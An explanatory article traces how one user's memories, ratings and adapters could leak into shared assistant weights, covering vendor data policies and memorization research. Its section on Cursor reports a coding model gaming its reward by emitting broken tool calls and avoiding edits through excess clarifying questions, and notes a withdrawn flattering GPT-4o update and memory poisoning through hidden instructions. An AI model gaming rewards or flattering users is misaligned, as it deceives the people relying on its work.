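# How one user's personalization can leak into models deployed to millions

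## Personal tuning and shared weights

Personalizing an AI assistant means adapting its answers to one user, based on that user's history, stated preferences or ratings. The assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text, and usually the same model answers millions of people. The developer updates this model from time to time, sometimes with material that users have supplied. Personalization leaks when something from one user's version of the assistant appears in the version everyone else gets.

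Ruth, an invented user, runs a joinery workshop. After a year, her assistant is blunt because she kept complaining about padding. It steers her to one timber merchant whenever she asks about materials. It also takes account of her epilepsy, which she mentioned once in a question about night shifts and bandsaws. What would have to happen for a stranger using the same product in another country to get blunt answers, be steered to Ruth's merchant, or see a remark about a joiner with epilepsy?

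Mostly it depends on where the system keeps what it has gathered about Ruth, and on what the developer does with that material afterwards.

### Notes in the prompt

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine which words are likely to follow a given text. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion. The *shared weights* are the weights of the model that serves all users. *Per-user state* is anything the system stores for one user alone, such as a list of memories or a chat history.

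The system reads the weights to answer a question, but only training changes them. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as a process that starts from weights Φ₀ and repeatedly adjusts them to make the example answers more probable. The final weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the original model.

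Most of what users call memory does not involve changing the model's weights. Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, that a conversation almost never changes the underlying model. Instead, the application saves notes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Loomba and Leong distinguish between what the model learned in training, the information it has during the current exchange, and what the application stores for later. Memory features involve the last two. When Ruth asks about oak, the software finds a note that she wants short answers and buys from one merchant, and adds it to the prompt with her question.

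ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A background process now reviews many conversations to keep a synthesized memory up to date. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the 2026 version, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July is later updated to say that they went. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can search a user's earlier chats through a tool call that the user can see. All of this is still text given to the model along with the user's question. If every copy of that text were removed, Ruth would get the same answers as anyone else. Deleting a chat may not remove every copy, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from.

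### Parameters for one user

The other place to put personalization is in parameters. Giving Ruth a fully fine-tuned model of her own would mean storing a second complete set of weights, which is hopeless at the scale of a consumer product. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. Hu and colleagues freeze the original weights and train a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

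W′ = W + sBA

Here W is a frozen matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns. B has n_out rows and only r columns, A has r rows and n_in columns, and s is a scaling constant. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The rank r limits BA to r independent directions of change. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values for one matrix as r(n_in + n_out), where r is the rank. With a typical dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, or 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is low in rank, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. Their GPT-3 adapters took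 about 35 megabytes each, so storing a hundred adapted versions of the model required about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

Hu and colleagues had adapters for tasks in mind, while *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives each user an adapter. The base model stays frozen, and the system trains the adapter on the user's own history and loads it when the user returns. Tan and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using the roughly 100 users with the longest histories for each task. In movie tagging, where the model predicts which tag a given user would apply, the adapter raised accuracy from 47.8% without personalization to 60.0%. Pasting four retrieved items from the user's history into the prompt, without the adapter, reached 62.2%, and combining the two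 reached 64.5%. So the adapter is a useful addition to history in the prompt, but hardly a replacement for it. One argument for using the adapter alone is privacy, since retrieved history has to go to whoever runs the central model. Tan and colleagues suggest leaving retrieval out for users who care most about that.

The practical objection to this design is storage. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, count 4.19 million parameters per user on Llama-2-7B, or 8.39 megabytes. (Rank-8 adapters on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the 32 layers give that total.) A million users would need more than eight terabytes, and *PLUME* (2026) calls a separate adapter for everyone prohibitive once there are many users. Newer designs shrink the personal part. Sui and colleagues train a common bank of adapter pieces on many users, then fit only eight numbers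 (16 bytes) for each new user. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, train a single network that takes a user's interactions as input and generates an adapter in one pass.

Personalization kept in per-user state does not by itself change the shared model. Ruth's bluntness, her merchant and her diagnosis can stay in a note or an eight-megabyte file indefinitely without reaching the stranger. A software fault could load her file into someone else's session. That would be a serious access-control failure, but it would not change the shared weights.

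Before training any personal adapters, Tan and colleagues train a general adapter for the task on other users' data and merge it into the base model. Xie and colleagues do the same with pooled examples from their training users. Neither group uses the target users' data in this step, so that data stays out of the shared weights. In a commercial product, however, the "other users" would also be customers. A design can keep each customer's adapter private and still use shared weights trained on earlier customers' data.

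### Training on judgements

Ruth has also been pressing the thumbs-down button on long answers. *Preference tuning* trains a model on judgements like this, which can be ratings of single answers or choices between two.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents DPO, which drops the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a good or bad rating of a single answer.

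KTO is the closest fit to a thumbs button because Ruth doesn't have to compare two answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that single ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, and in their tests KTO matched or beat DPO on models from one billion to 30 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers can also collect new feedback on the updated model's answers, use it to refine the reward model, and train again.

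RLHF and DPO usually rest on the same formula for how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The prompt is x, the two answers are y₁ and y₂, r is the reward, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If seven raters out of ten pick the blunt answer, training pushes its reward towards 0.85 above the other answer's, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70.

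The formula has no term for who chose each answer. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) shows that it therefore assumes everyone shares one set of preferences, and that a reward model which fits its training data perfectly reproduces the vote share for each pair of answers. The assumption is reasonable for factual accuracy. For bluntness, it means that Ruth's click is counted as an opinion about everyone's answers, although she meant it as an instruction about her own. RLHF and DPO limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, but the limit applies to the total change, regardless of whose preference caused it.

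None of the three methods has to change shared weights. A developer could run DPO on Ruth's ratings and update only her adapter, and her preferences would not affect other users. Whether one user's preferences spread depends on which weights the training run is allowed to change.

### Facts and habits

Ruth's three items would leak in different ways. An *information leak* happens when the shared model reveals facts about a user, or reveals that the user's data was in its training set. The epilepsy would be an information leak. A *behaviour leak* happens when a habit, belief or goal learned from some users' data appears in answers to others, as the bluntness would. The merchant could be either. If the model tells the stranger that a certain joiner buys from that firm, it has leaked information about Ruth. If it only puts the firm at the top of every list of timber suppliers, that is a behaviour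 leak, because nothing in the answer can be traced to her.

Stripping names and diagnoses from chat logs before training should help keep the epilepsy diagnosis from leaking, but it would not stop the bluntness from leaking, because a blunt style contains no personal data to strip. An auditor can also search for a leaked fact, but may mistake a leaked habit for the way the model has always talked.

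Ruth never meant to change anyone else's assistant, so any leak from her would be accidental. The merchant might try to change other people's assistants by opening a few hundred accounts and approving every answer that names the firm. Somebody else might write prompts designed to extract Ruth's details from the model. Loomba and Leong point out that attackers can also target stored memory, because anyone who can plant text in it, for instance through a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, can influence later answers. As long as the memory stays in per-user state, the damage is limited to one user. If the developer trains on memories, the planted text becomes training data too. Deliberate leaks are probably harder to stop, because an attacker can choose the data for its effect and repeat it as often as necessary, while Ruth's remark about bandsaws appears once among millions of conversations.

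### Three ways into the shared weights

The stranger can encounter something of Ruth's through the model itself only if somebody uses her material to change the shared weights. There are three ways to do this.

The developer can train on chats and memories, as OpenAI may do with personal accounts while the relevant setting is on. The chat itself still does not change the weights, because the training happens later, in a separate run. Memories may be more sensitive than chats, because a memory summary condenses a year of conversation into what is particular to Ruth, while a single chat about bandsaws contains mostly information about the tool.

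The developer can also train on ratings. This will often carry less risk of leaking facts, but a rating is useless without the prompt and answer it refers to, so the training data must include that text. If Ruth approved an answer that mentioned her seizures, that answer becomes a training example, and DPO would raise its probability word by word.

The developer can also merge adapters. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA so that the adapter's update, BA, can be scaled, added to the frozen weights and stored with them as an ordinary model. A model made this way from Ruth's adapter is private if only she uses it, but it becomes shared once the developer serves it to everyone, with or without other users' adapters blended in. The merge transfers only a few million numbers, not chat logs or ratings, but Tan and colleagues train such adapters specifically to hold a user's behaviour and preferences.

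One advantage of merging over the other two methods is that an operator can undo it. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers the original weights, so the operator can remove Ruth's adapter if they have kept a copy of it and have not trained the merged model any further. Training on pooled chats or ratings produces a single ΔΦ from everyone's data at once, so the operator cannot isolate Ruth's contribution and subtract it.

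## How personal data and ratings reach shared training

Suppose Ruth has a personal ChatGPT account and has never opened its settings. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. While it stays on, OpenAI may train on her prompts, the model's answers, and the images and files in her chats. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for an end-of-year review feature, adds saved memories to the list. So both the bandsaw question and any memory ChatGPT saved from it could go into a training set.

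OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, unless they opt out. It doesn't say what share of eligible chats it selects or in what form it trains on them. Ruth can find out that her chats are eligible, but not whether OpenAI has ever used one.

ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and model training, so Ruth could turn off memory and still supply training data, or opt out of training and keep memory on.

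### Defaults at Google and Anthropic

According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (last revised in summer 2026), Google saves the chats, files and photos that users share with Gemini, its assistant, while the Keep Activity setting is on. It trains generative models on this data, and human reviewers read a subset of the chats. Google leaves out audio and the video from live sessions by default.

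Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, apart from chats that users reported or its safety systems flagged. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* then gave existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), an analysis for the monitoring project Open Terms Archive, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair, since every user is asked but those who don't want their chats used must now refuse. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists two further revisions, in January and July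 2026, neither of which changed the training choice.

The rules would be different if Ruth's workshop paid for a business account. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces, or on data sent through its API. Anthropic's change of terms also excluded its commercial products. All three companies offer consumers a temporary or incognito chat that they do not use to improve their models, although at OpenAI a temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if the user saves it.

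### What a thumbs-down releases

Now suppose Ruth turns off "Improve the model for everyone", and a week later presses thumbs-down because an answer is too long. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including any mention of her epilepsy ten messages earlier. A version of the same page dated 13 March 2026 explains the opt-out without mentioning this exception, so even a careful reader could have wrongly concluded that the opt-out covered rated conversations.

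Google's rule is broader. If a user sends feedback while Keep Activity is off, Google collects it along with context that can include the last 24 hours of chats and any content in them, such as uploads and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google can use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

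When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, including any custom styles and conversation preferences. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on this feedback, but it removes the link to the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

Collecting the earlier messages in a conversation along with feedback makes technical sense, because the answer depended on them. The reason for including other chats from the same day when a user complains about one answer is less clear, though Google says they can help it understand the feedback. These rules are most likely to surprise people who opted out of supplying training data but still use the feedback buttons, since they probably think of a thumbs-down as a message about one answer.

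Training opt-outs have other exceptions besides ratings. OpenAI may train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, even when the user has turned training off. Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its Safeguards team. Those models may be separate from Claude, so this exception may never affect Claude's shared weights. Google's exception is the vaguest, because Gemini settings do not control whether Google processes chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

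### Mail and photos

Personal Intelligence, which Google launched in January 2026, lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data if the user turns on the connections, which are off by default. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes asking for the family minivan's licence-plate number at a tyre shop, which Gemini found in a picture in Google Photos. According to Woodward, Google does not train directly on the photo library or the Gmail inbox, but it does train on data such as the prompt and the response, after taking steps to filter or obfuscate personal data.

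In this example, however, the response contained the plate number. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a longer Google paper from the same month, gives a fuller list of the training material, including the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help Gemini answer, and an excerpt from an email is part of that email. If Ruth connected her Gmail and asked when her next neurology appointment was, Google could keep its promise about her inbox and still have the date and the hospital's name in a response that it may train on. Only the filter would keep those details out of the training data, and neither Woodward nor Venkatachary gives a figure for how much it misses.

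Anthropic similarly excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from training, but not text that someone has copied from them into the conversation. Its list of eligible material includes custom styles and preferences but does not mention Claude's memory of earlier chats.

### Opting out afterwards

The effect of opting out of training later depends on the company. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations. Anthropic also stops using earlier chats in future training, but according to its *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training. Deleting a chat has the same limit. If Ruth's bandsaw question went into a training run in March and she deletes it in June, the model trained in that run does not change.

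Agreeing to training also affects how long a company keeps the text. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days if the user doesn't. If its systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it can keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but it keeps chats that a human reviewer has looked at for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI clears deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account.

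Under that last exception, removing the account link makes it harder for an employee to look Ruth up, but also harder for anyone to find her chat when she asks for its deletion. The text may still identify her if it mentions a joinery workshop, a small town and epilepsy.

The companies do more than remove account links. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes tools that filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Neither company gives an error rate with these statements.

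### Six developers' policies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and FAQs. They then opened new accounts and added whatever the chatbots linked to, for a total of 28 documents. They coded these by hand, mainly against the principles in California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

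The study's main finding is that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default, counting Anthropic's change later that year. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training on chats. The team relied instead on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company may retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The study's comparison table lists Amazon's default as not specified.

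King and colleagues also concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google stated in its policy that it trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 who had opted in. The team inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI trained on teenagers' chats because they allowed accounts from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers. The inference was reasonable at the time. OpenAI has since added a rule that a parent or guardian may control the training setting on a linked teen account.

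Only Microsoft described removing identifiers such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. None of the six companies explained how it stores and processes chat histories and memories, or made clear when it separates them from a user's identity. The team found explicit statements about training on feedback only at Anthropic and Google. It coded OpenAI as not specified, although OpenAI's help pages now state this plainly. Part of the problem is that the rules are spread across several documents. The team needed six for OpenAI alone, and in nearly every case the narrower policies described practices that the main policy left out.

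A study of policies can't establish what happens inside a company. When a policy says a developer "may" train on chats, King and colleagues assume that it does unless it says otherwise. This matches OpenAI's own description and is a sensible presumption for the other developers. A developer might also filter chats more thoroughly than it discloses, as the team acknowledges.

### What ChatGPT remembered about 80 people

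Outsiders have been able to study saved memories more closely, because European data-protection law (the GDPR) entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data and donated it. The team searched the files for every time ChatGPT had updated its memory and found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

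About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from the GDPR's specially protected categories, most commonly health. Among participants with memories, 91% had personal data in them and 35% had health information. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks, so Ruth's epilepsy should have stayed out of her memory file, but ChatGPT quite possibly saved it anyway.

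The team also found at least one mental state in 52% of the entries. Most were desires, a category that covers preferences and goals. Others were more intimate. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded a user's heavy reliance on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) put this finding in its headline, but the 52% would also include an entry such as "wants to learn Italian".

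Dash and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to label the entries. Its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% for personal data, so the 28% figure is rough. To identify requests, the researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and they report that ChatGPT initiated 96% of the entries without a request. The phrases they list are in English, but 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

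The paper's claim that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote is weaker than it sounds, because it is based on the fraction of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, and a long history will contain most ordinary words. In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged 77% of the memories to be direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, 14% to be logical inferences, and the remaining 9% to have weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. This is probably true, but the same kind of inference could turn a question asked for a relative into a fact about the user.

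Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* ran a similar analysis on 12,112 memories from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. It was a quick first pass that used GPT-5 to label the memories. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. But 23 contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and one contained a working database username and password. More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child, a spouse or a colleague. If Ruth has asked ChatGPT how to handle her apprentice's lateness, she can switch off training on her chats, but he can't.

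Both studies show what the saved memories contained, and OpenAI's own text permits training on them, but neither study shows that OpenAI did so. Dash and colleagues examined the older design, in which ChatGPT wrote separate notes during a conversation. The synthesized memory in OpenAI's 2026 system may well be richer than the 2,050 entries, but nobody has yet published a comparable count.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

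OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish rules about what data can enter training, but much less about what happens to it afterwards. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an account of the whole cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning on how people use the product.

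Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and the editor records how users respond to the model's suggestions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and converts the responses into a reward signal, the score that the model is trained to increase. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through a set of coding tests to check for serious regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and repeats the cycle.

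The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the training "on-policy", or nearly so, which means that the answers in the training data came from the same version of the model that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues explain that older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, and the method needs large batches to make progress.

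A programmer can supply feedback without pressing a thumbs button, by keeping an edit or sending an irritated follow-up. Because the update applies to all the weights, what the model learns from one programmer's reactions reaches everyone who gets the next checkpoint. The large batches should dilute any one person's effect, but the paper by Jackson and colleagues does not describe a cap on individual contributions or specify whose sessions the loop includes.

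In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, the training made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and don't make clear whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative changes. The gains look modest but useful, particularly if later cycles add to them.

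The model also learned to exploit the scoring twice. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task the model gets right 30% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because the example is discarded. Training therefore made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely but did not discourage broken calls, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

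In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Programmers sometimes want such questions, but the reward function never penalized asking too many. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

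No user had asked for either habit. Both came from how Cursor turned users' ordinary reactions into scores, and the updates that produced them went to the shared model.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in training on simulated tasks, because real people trying to finish their work will object, and each attempt serves as a bug report. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that users object to the right things. They may not object to flattery, for example, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered people. The argument also assumes that the fault shows up in a number that somebody is watching. A collapse in editing is easy to see on a chart of editing rates, but a slight preference for one software library, or one timber merchant, could last through many five-hour cycles without changing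 any of the measures that Cursor reports.

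## How a shared model memorizes one user's data

Suppose Ruth's question about night shifts and bandsaws passes the filters and enters a training run with millions of other chats. The shared weights may retain only a slightly better model of how people ask about machinery, or they may also retain her sentence about epilepsy almost word for word. *Memorization* means that a model retains specific training examples, so that somebody can detect or reproduce them.

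### Why training stores a rare string

The *loss* on a text is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. Every training step changes the weights to lower the loss on the current batch. For grammar, or the way people usually describe a fault in a machine, thousands of texts push the weights in the same direction. But no other text helps the model predict a random number. If it can only guess, it gives each digit a probability of 1/10, which adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per digit to the loss. Training can reduce this only by tying those particular digits to the words around them, and the loss doesn't distinguish between learning a useful pattern and memorizing somebody's phone number.

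In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can memorize a single sentence from its training data. Their model had about 600,000 parameters, much too few to store the whole dataset. They trained it on five megabytes of financial news plus one extra sentence containing a social security number, and stopped when the loss on held-out text was at its lowest. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

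*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu et al., 2026) describes memorization as the part of a model's fit that training records do not share. Its best evidence comes from synthetic job applications, where the model had to produce each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule computed from details in the application. The model learned an easy rule within a few passes over the data and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, it instead tied each number to the applicant's name and ID. The applications were identical in both cases, so the difference came from whether the model could learn the rule.

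Developers commonly stop training once the loss on held-out text stops improving. This reduces memorization, but it protects rare data least. In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a training set of 2,000 examples, 20 of which asked for an applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the application. When the model trained on those 20 alone, it reached its best checkpoint after one pass, because it had nothing general to learn from them. When it trained on the full set, the other 1,980 examples kept improving the overall loss for several more passes, and the model memorized the 20 numbers far more strongly because it saw them again on each pass. As an epileptic joiner among millions of users, Ruth is in much the same position, although the size of the dataset reduces her risk, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that models memorize less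 of each example when they train on more of them.

### Canaries and exposure

The most direct way to measure memorization is *extraction*, which means prompting the model until it outputs the training text. Extraction can miss a string that the model has stored. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on the sentence "The random number is 281265017" and found that the most likely first digit after the opening words was 0, so a casual user would have got the wrong number. Yet the model assigned the complete sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with any other nine-digit number.

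They therefore measured the rank of the secret. An invented secret that a tester puts in the training data is called a *canary*, and its *exposure* is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true string)

where rank 1 is the candidate that the model considers most probable. There are 10⁹ nine-digit numbers, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 − 0, or about 30 bits, which is the maximum. At rank 1,000 it has about 20 bits, and in the middle of the list it has 1. Someone guessing at random would need about 500 million tries on average to find the number, while someone guessing in the order of the model's ranking would get a rank-1 canary first time. In this experiment the runner-up differed from the canary by one digit, and the model considered it about 15 times less probable.

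Carlini and colleagues also tested Gmail's Smart Compose, a commercial product that suggests how to finish a sentence. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. They inserted phrases of randomly chosen words between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion sequences of words. The phrases inserted least often had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 copies gave an exposure of only 10, which puts the phrase in the top thousandth of candidates but is far too low to extract it.

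This is the most reassuring result for Ruth, and it comes from real private data at a large scale. But Smart Compose was an older type of network with millions of parameters, far fewer than a current chat model has. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier work that used only prompts to extract training text, including contact details, from a production chat model. That doesn't establish that any of the text came from users' conversations. Most of the later evidence comes from open or research models with at most 32 billion parameters.

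### Secrets that appear only in the answer

Repeating a secret makes it easier to recover, but repetition matters less than what else is in the training example. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on chat examples whose answers contained a four-digit code. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 4 bits, and codes that appeared 16 times reached the maximum.

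Those codes appeared in the answer but not in the prompt. The researchers also tested the opposite case while training GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, to classify bank customers' queries. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the prompt contained the code, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when they blanked the code out of the prompt. The loss in this kind of training covers only the answer, so a model can lower it by copying a code from the prompt without storing it. When the researchers swapped in a different code at test time, the model copied the new one every time.

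So Ruth may be fairly safe if she mentions her epilepsy and the assistant repeats it back to her. The risk is greater when the answer contains a detail that the training prompt lacks. This could happen with the licence-plate number that Gemini found in a user's photo. If the training example left out the photo and the filter missed the number, the model would have to memorize it. A filter that removes a detail from the prompt but misses it in the answer could therefore do more harm than no filter. Google has not said how it assembles these examples.

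Memorization also depends on when the data appears in training, and the effect of timing varies with the learning rate (the size of each training step). Schwarzschild and colleagues moved the same eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last fifth. With a constant learning rate, median exposure rose from 3.7 to the maximum. With a learning rate that shrank over the run, it fell from 8.8 to 1.3, because the late examples came when the steps were small.

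A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the run. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the run also included canaries with more repetitions. A developer therefore can't use one test to set a safe number of repetitions for every later run. How much the model retains about Ruth may depend partly on what other users put into the same training set.

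It is unclear whether larger models leak more. Earlier studies found that they reproduce more of their training text, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the same when they trained past the point of lowest held-out loss. When they stopped at that point, they found no consistent effect of size between 70 million and about one billion parameters. In some comparisons, the larger model looked safer only because it had a lower learning rate. These results don't justify assuming that a bigger model must leak more, or that Ruth's data will disappear among everything else it learns from.

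### Recognizing a text

A model can leak information about Ruth without reproducing anything she wrote. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The usual method compares the tuned model's loss on that text with the loss of a *reference model*, typically the same model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on this text more than on similar texts, the text was probably in the training data.

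*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du et al., 2026) shows why averaging the improvement over a whole text works poorly. On educational text, the average improvement per token was 0.393 for texts in the training set and 0.331 for the others. The largest improvements came from words common throughout the field, which became easier to predict whether or not a text was in the training set. The paper's attack instead compares the two models over many stretches of a few tokens and counts how many stretches suggest the text was in the training set, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the result.

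Across eleven datasets, the attack achieved an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training set, so random guessing gives 0.5. When set to wrongly flag 1% of outside texts, the attack caught 14.6% of the training texts.

These are strong results for an attack on models with a few billion parameters, but the attack would not work well for searching millions of chats. If someone tested 100,000 chats, of which 100 had been in the training set, it would correctly flag about 15 of those 100 and mistakenly flag 999 others. The attack is much more useful against a small, specialized training set, where a large share of the candidates are likely to be members.

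### Recognizing a person

Membership inference requires the exact text, so an attacker would already need a copy of Ruth's chat. *User inference* asks whether any of a person's data was in the training set, and requires only some other samples of their writing. For m samples x₁ to x_m, the score is

T = (1/m) Σ log[p_tuned(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ)]

where p_tuned is the probability that the tuned model gives to a sample and p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose an attacker has three of Ruth's emails, and the tuned model considers them four times, twice and exactly as probable as the reference does. The natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1 are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so T is about 0.69. If T is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that Ruth's data was used.

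This can work even if none of the three emails was in the training set. Ruth's writing has recurring features, such as her signature, her merchant's name and the way she complains about padding. Training on some of her messages makes these features more probable, and therefore her other messages too. The reference model corrects for text to which any model would assign a high probability.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues were the first to apply this to large language models, in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an early open model, on three collections of text, and left a tenth of each person's texts out of training for the attacker to use. The AUC figures below are for the 125-million-parameter version.

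| Dataset | "Users" | Texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 91,000 | 88% |
| CC News | 2,839 news sites | 660,000 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 1,002,000 | 56% |

In an idealized case where both models fit their data perfectly, Kandpal and colleagues proved that the average score for a user lies between two limits:

log α + KL < average T ≤ α · χ²

Here α is the user's share of the training data, and KL and χ² are two standard measures of how much the user's writing differs from everyone else's. The people most at risk are those who supply a lot of the data or write distinctively. The Enron senders did both, since there were only 136 of them and their emails contained names and signatures. If Ruth supplied one text in a million, log α would be about −13.8, and the lower limit would guarantee a positive score only if her writing were distinctive enough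 for KL to exceed 13.8.

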